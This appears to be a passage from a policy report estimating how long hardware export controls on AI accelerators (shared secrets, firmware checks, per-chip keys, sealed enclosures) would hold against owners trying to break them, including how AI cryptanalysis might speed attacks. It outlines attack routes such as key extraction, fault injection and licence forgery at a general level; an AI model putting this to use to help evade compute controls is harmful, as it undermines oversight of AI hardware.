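The forecasts below assume that a skilled, well-funded owner starts trying to break the control when the chips first go on sale. They cover the time until the owner first succeeds, which the public might not hear about. The ranges are wide because the forecasts are judgements drawn from a few dissimilar cases.

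| Control | Time to a private working break | What the break opens |
|---|---|---|
| A secret shared by all chips | 6 months to 2 years | Every chip |
| A firmware check | 1 to 3 years, or weeks if the maker blunders | Every chip if the flaw is in software; one at a time if it needs fault injection |
| A secret unique to each chip | 2 to 4 years for the first chip | One chip per extraction |
| A sealed enclosure with inspections | Longer than the chip's useful life, while inspections continue | One enclosure at a time |

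The shared secrets in DVD players, HD DVD players and the first Xbox lasted between 6 and 34 months. HDCP's secret lasted far longer, but recovering it probably took only months. An owner who badly wanted such a secret would probably recover it within two years, unless the maker had made it inaccessible to software and kept it off exposed wires.

Firmware checks have a similar record, and Nvidia undid part of its own mining limit within three weeks by releasing the wrong driver. But chip makers can at least repair firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, so a chip would stop working unless its owner installed the latest fix. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a fix by at most three months. This wouldn't help if the flaw were in the boot ROM, or if the owner had already disabled the part that checks licences.

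When each chip has its own secret, the time needed to extract one matters more than the date of the first success. Suppose an owner needs about 2,000 chips and has 20 technicians. If each extraction takes one person a day, they finish in 100 working days. If it takes a month, they need about eight years, and the chips will be obsolete long before then. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper, which favours the attacker. But Petrie points out that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit the circuits of current accelerators. These estimates would not hold if an attacker found a flaw that exposed keys without laboratory work, as the TEE.fail team did on Intel's server processors.

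The forecast for enclosures depends heavily on the inspections. Nobody has shown that an enclosure for a hot, fast accelerator could be as strong as IBM's module for banks. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. An owner who expelled the inspectors could work openly and ruin some chips while learning. In that case it seems plausible that an enclosure would hold for one to three years, but this is little better than a guess.

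### Would the control last until it mattered?

A new control is of limited use while its targets can still train on older chips that don't have it. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be possible for 2.7 to 3.9 years. By that estimate, a hardware control that lasted 22 months, the median in the historical comparison, would fail 10 to 25 months before its targets could no longer use older chips instead.

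Designing a shared secret into new chips would take years, and the protection might fail before it was needed, which is a strong reason not to do it. A firmware check could avoid the wait if manufacturers installed it on existing accelerators. Unique keys and enclosures would take longer to arrive, but they have a better chance of outlasting the older chips. Enclosures that only reveal tampering might arrive sooner, because Petrie and Aarne think engineers could fit them to existing data centres within one to three years.

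Manufacturers could also repair the control in each new generation of chips. Attackers would still keep their equipment and experience, as hackers did when they moved from the first Xbox to the Xbox 360. O'Gara and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that these repairs would make attackers start again about every two years.

Regular replacement could keep most computing power under control even if owners eventually break the control on each generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips multiplies by about 2.3 each year. At that rate, chips more than two years old provide only 19% of the total (1 ÷ 2.3²). If owners broke each generation exactly two years after its release, 81% of computing power would still be under control at any time. The figure would be 57% if they needed one year and 92%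 if they needed three. The calculation assumes that growth continues, that every new chip has the control, and that no flaw carries over from one generation to the next. It also applies only to the world's total, and one smuggler's stock could consist entirely of unlocked chips.

### Will AI shorten these times?

The clearest sign that it might comes from mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that an international team designed to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher working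 with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest key size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended strength. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, and one found a way to use the crucial idea after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

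This kind of attack could matter to chip controls because accelerators would use signatures to check firmware and licences. If somebody found a practical flaw in the signature scheme, every owner could forge licences without opening a chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures, many of which are new and less scrutinised than older schemes. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), public-key schemes like these are more exposed to AI than symmetric ciphers such as AES, because they depend on a few neatly structured mathematical problems. Petrie proposes using several different algorithms on the same chip, including symmetric ones. But a symmetric cipher needs a secret key on the chip, which an attacker could try to extract.

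Physical attacks resemble the HAWK work in two ways. First, Cryptography Engineering observed that the model had applied known tools more thoroughly and had not invented fundamentally new mathematics. Console hackers mostly used known techniques too. Voltage glitching, for example, was already old when Gaasedelen used it on the Xbox One. Second, success is easy to recognise, because an attacker can see whether the HAWK attack recovers a key or a hacked chip runs the forbidden program. Anthropic also reported an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, which was harder to check because nobody could run the attack in practice. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

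But an AI model can test thousands of mathematical ideas without new hardware, while a physical attack requires chips, instruments and someone to connect them. Each physical attempt takes as long as the chip needs to restart, and a bad one may destroy the chip. HAWK's specification was public, whereas accelerator designs are mostly secret. Emulators can replace some of the physical work, as they did for Gaasedelen, but only after someone has extracted enough information to build them.

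Some evidence already suggests that AI speeds up hardware attacks. In *AI go Beep Boop!*, Laurie (2026) described six weeks of failed attempts to glitch a chip, followed by success in seven minutes with advice from ChatGPT. Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent in side-channel analysis of cryptographic hardware. Neither case involved an AI accelerator, and Laurie's report is one expert's account of one job.

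In the cost model, AI would mainly make attacks cheaper to develop. If the development cost fell from $20 million to $2 million, an attack that ruined 5% of chips would be profitable for owners with more than 267 chips, rather than 2,667, and many smaller owners could afford to try it. An attack that ruined 25% would still never be profitable. AI therefore threatens shared secrets and firmware checks most, and these are now more likely to last for the short end of their forecast ranges than the long end. It would threaten a good enclosure less, unless it also helped attackers ruin fewer chips.

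Designers can use the same tools. In July 2026, Texas A&M's SETH Lab ran the *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, which tested whether AI could break a chip's security before the chip was manufactured. Finding a flaw at that stage is especially valuable in a boot ROM. But the boot ROM of a chip designed in 2027 might have to withstand the AI models of 2032. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. And some of the owners a control is meant to restrain will be AI companies, with better models than the chip's designers had.

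### Is a temporary control worth having?

Rohlf (2024) doubts that these controls can work for long, and compares them to DRM. He expects an adversary to find and exploit any flaw, because evading export controls is worth far more than unlocking an iPhone. In his view, a control must be "near perfect to provide long term value", and the cost of defeating it must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. He adds that a control achieves nothing if the adversary can get equally powerful chips that lack one.

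Rohlf's condition about cost is sound but not sufficient. In the model above, at $500 of work per chip, the total cost of the attack rises in proportion to the number of chips, yet the attack is still very profitable. A control also has to make each attempt expensive or risky.

The industry's objections are more commercial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia fears losing foreign customers who distrust tracked chips. Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. If customers turned to other suppliers, the regulator would lose some of the advantage of having so few manufacturers.

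Supporters reply that a control can be useful without being permanent or perfect. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would impose costs on smugglers and give investigators leads, which it recommends following up with physical inspections. But it finds "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, and describes the cost as feasible but not trivial. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering for *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that such checks would let the United States sell more chips to partly trusted countries. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, ask only that cheating should cost most owners more than they gain from it.

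The supporters and Rohlf disagree partly about which owners the control has to stop. The supporters are more convincing about owners who would cheat only in secret, because the risk of an inspection can deter them even if the lock is fairly weak. Rohlf's case is stronger when the owner is a state that openly defies an agreement and can attack the chips for as long as it likes.

Even then, a delay could be useful. If a state seized a large stock of locked accelerators and took a year to unlock them, the world's total computing power might grow to 2.3 times its size in that year, which would cut the stock's share by more than half. Other governments would also have a year to respond, but only if they learned of the seizure when it happened. If the state had secretly defeated the locks beforehand, it could use the chips immediately.
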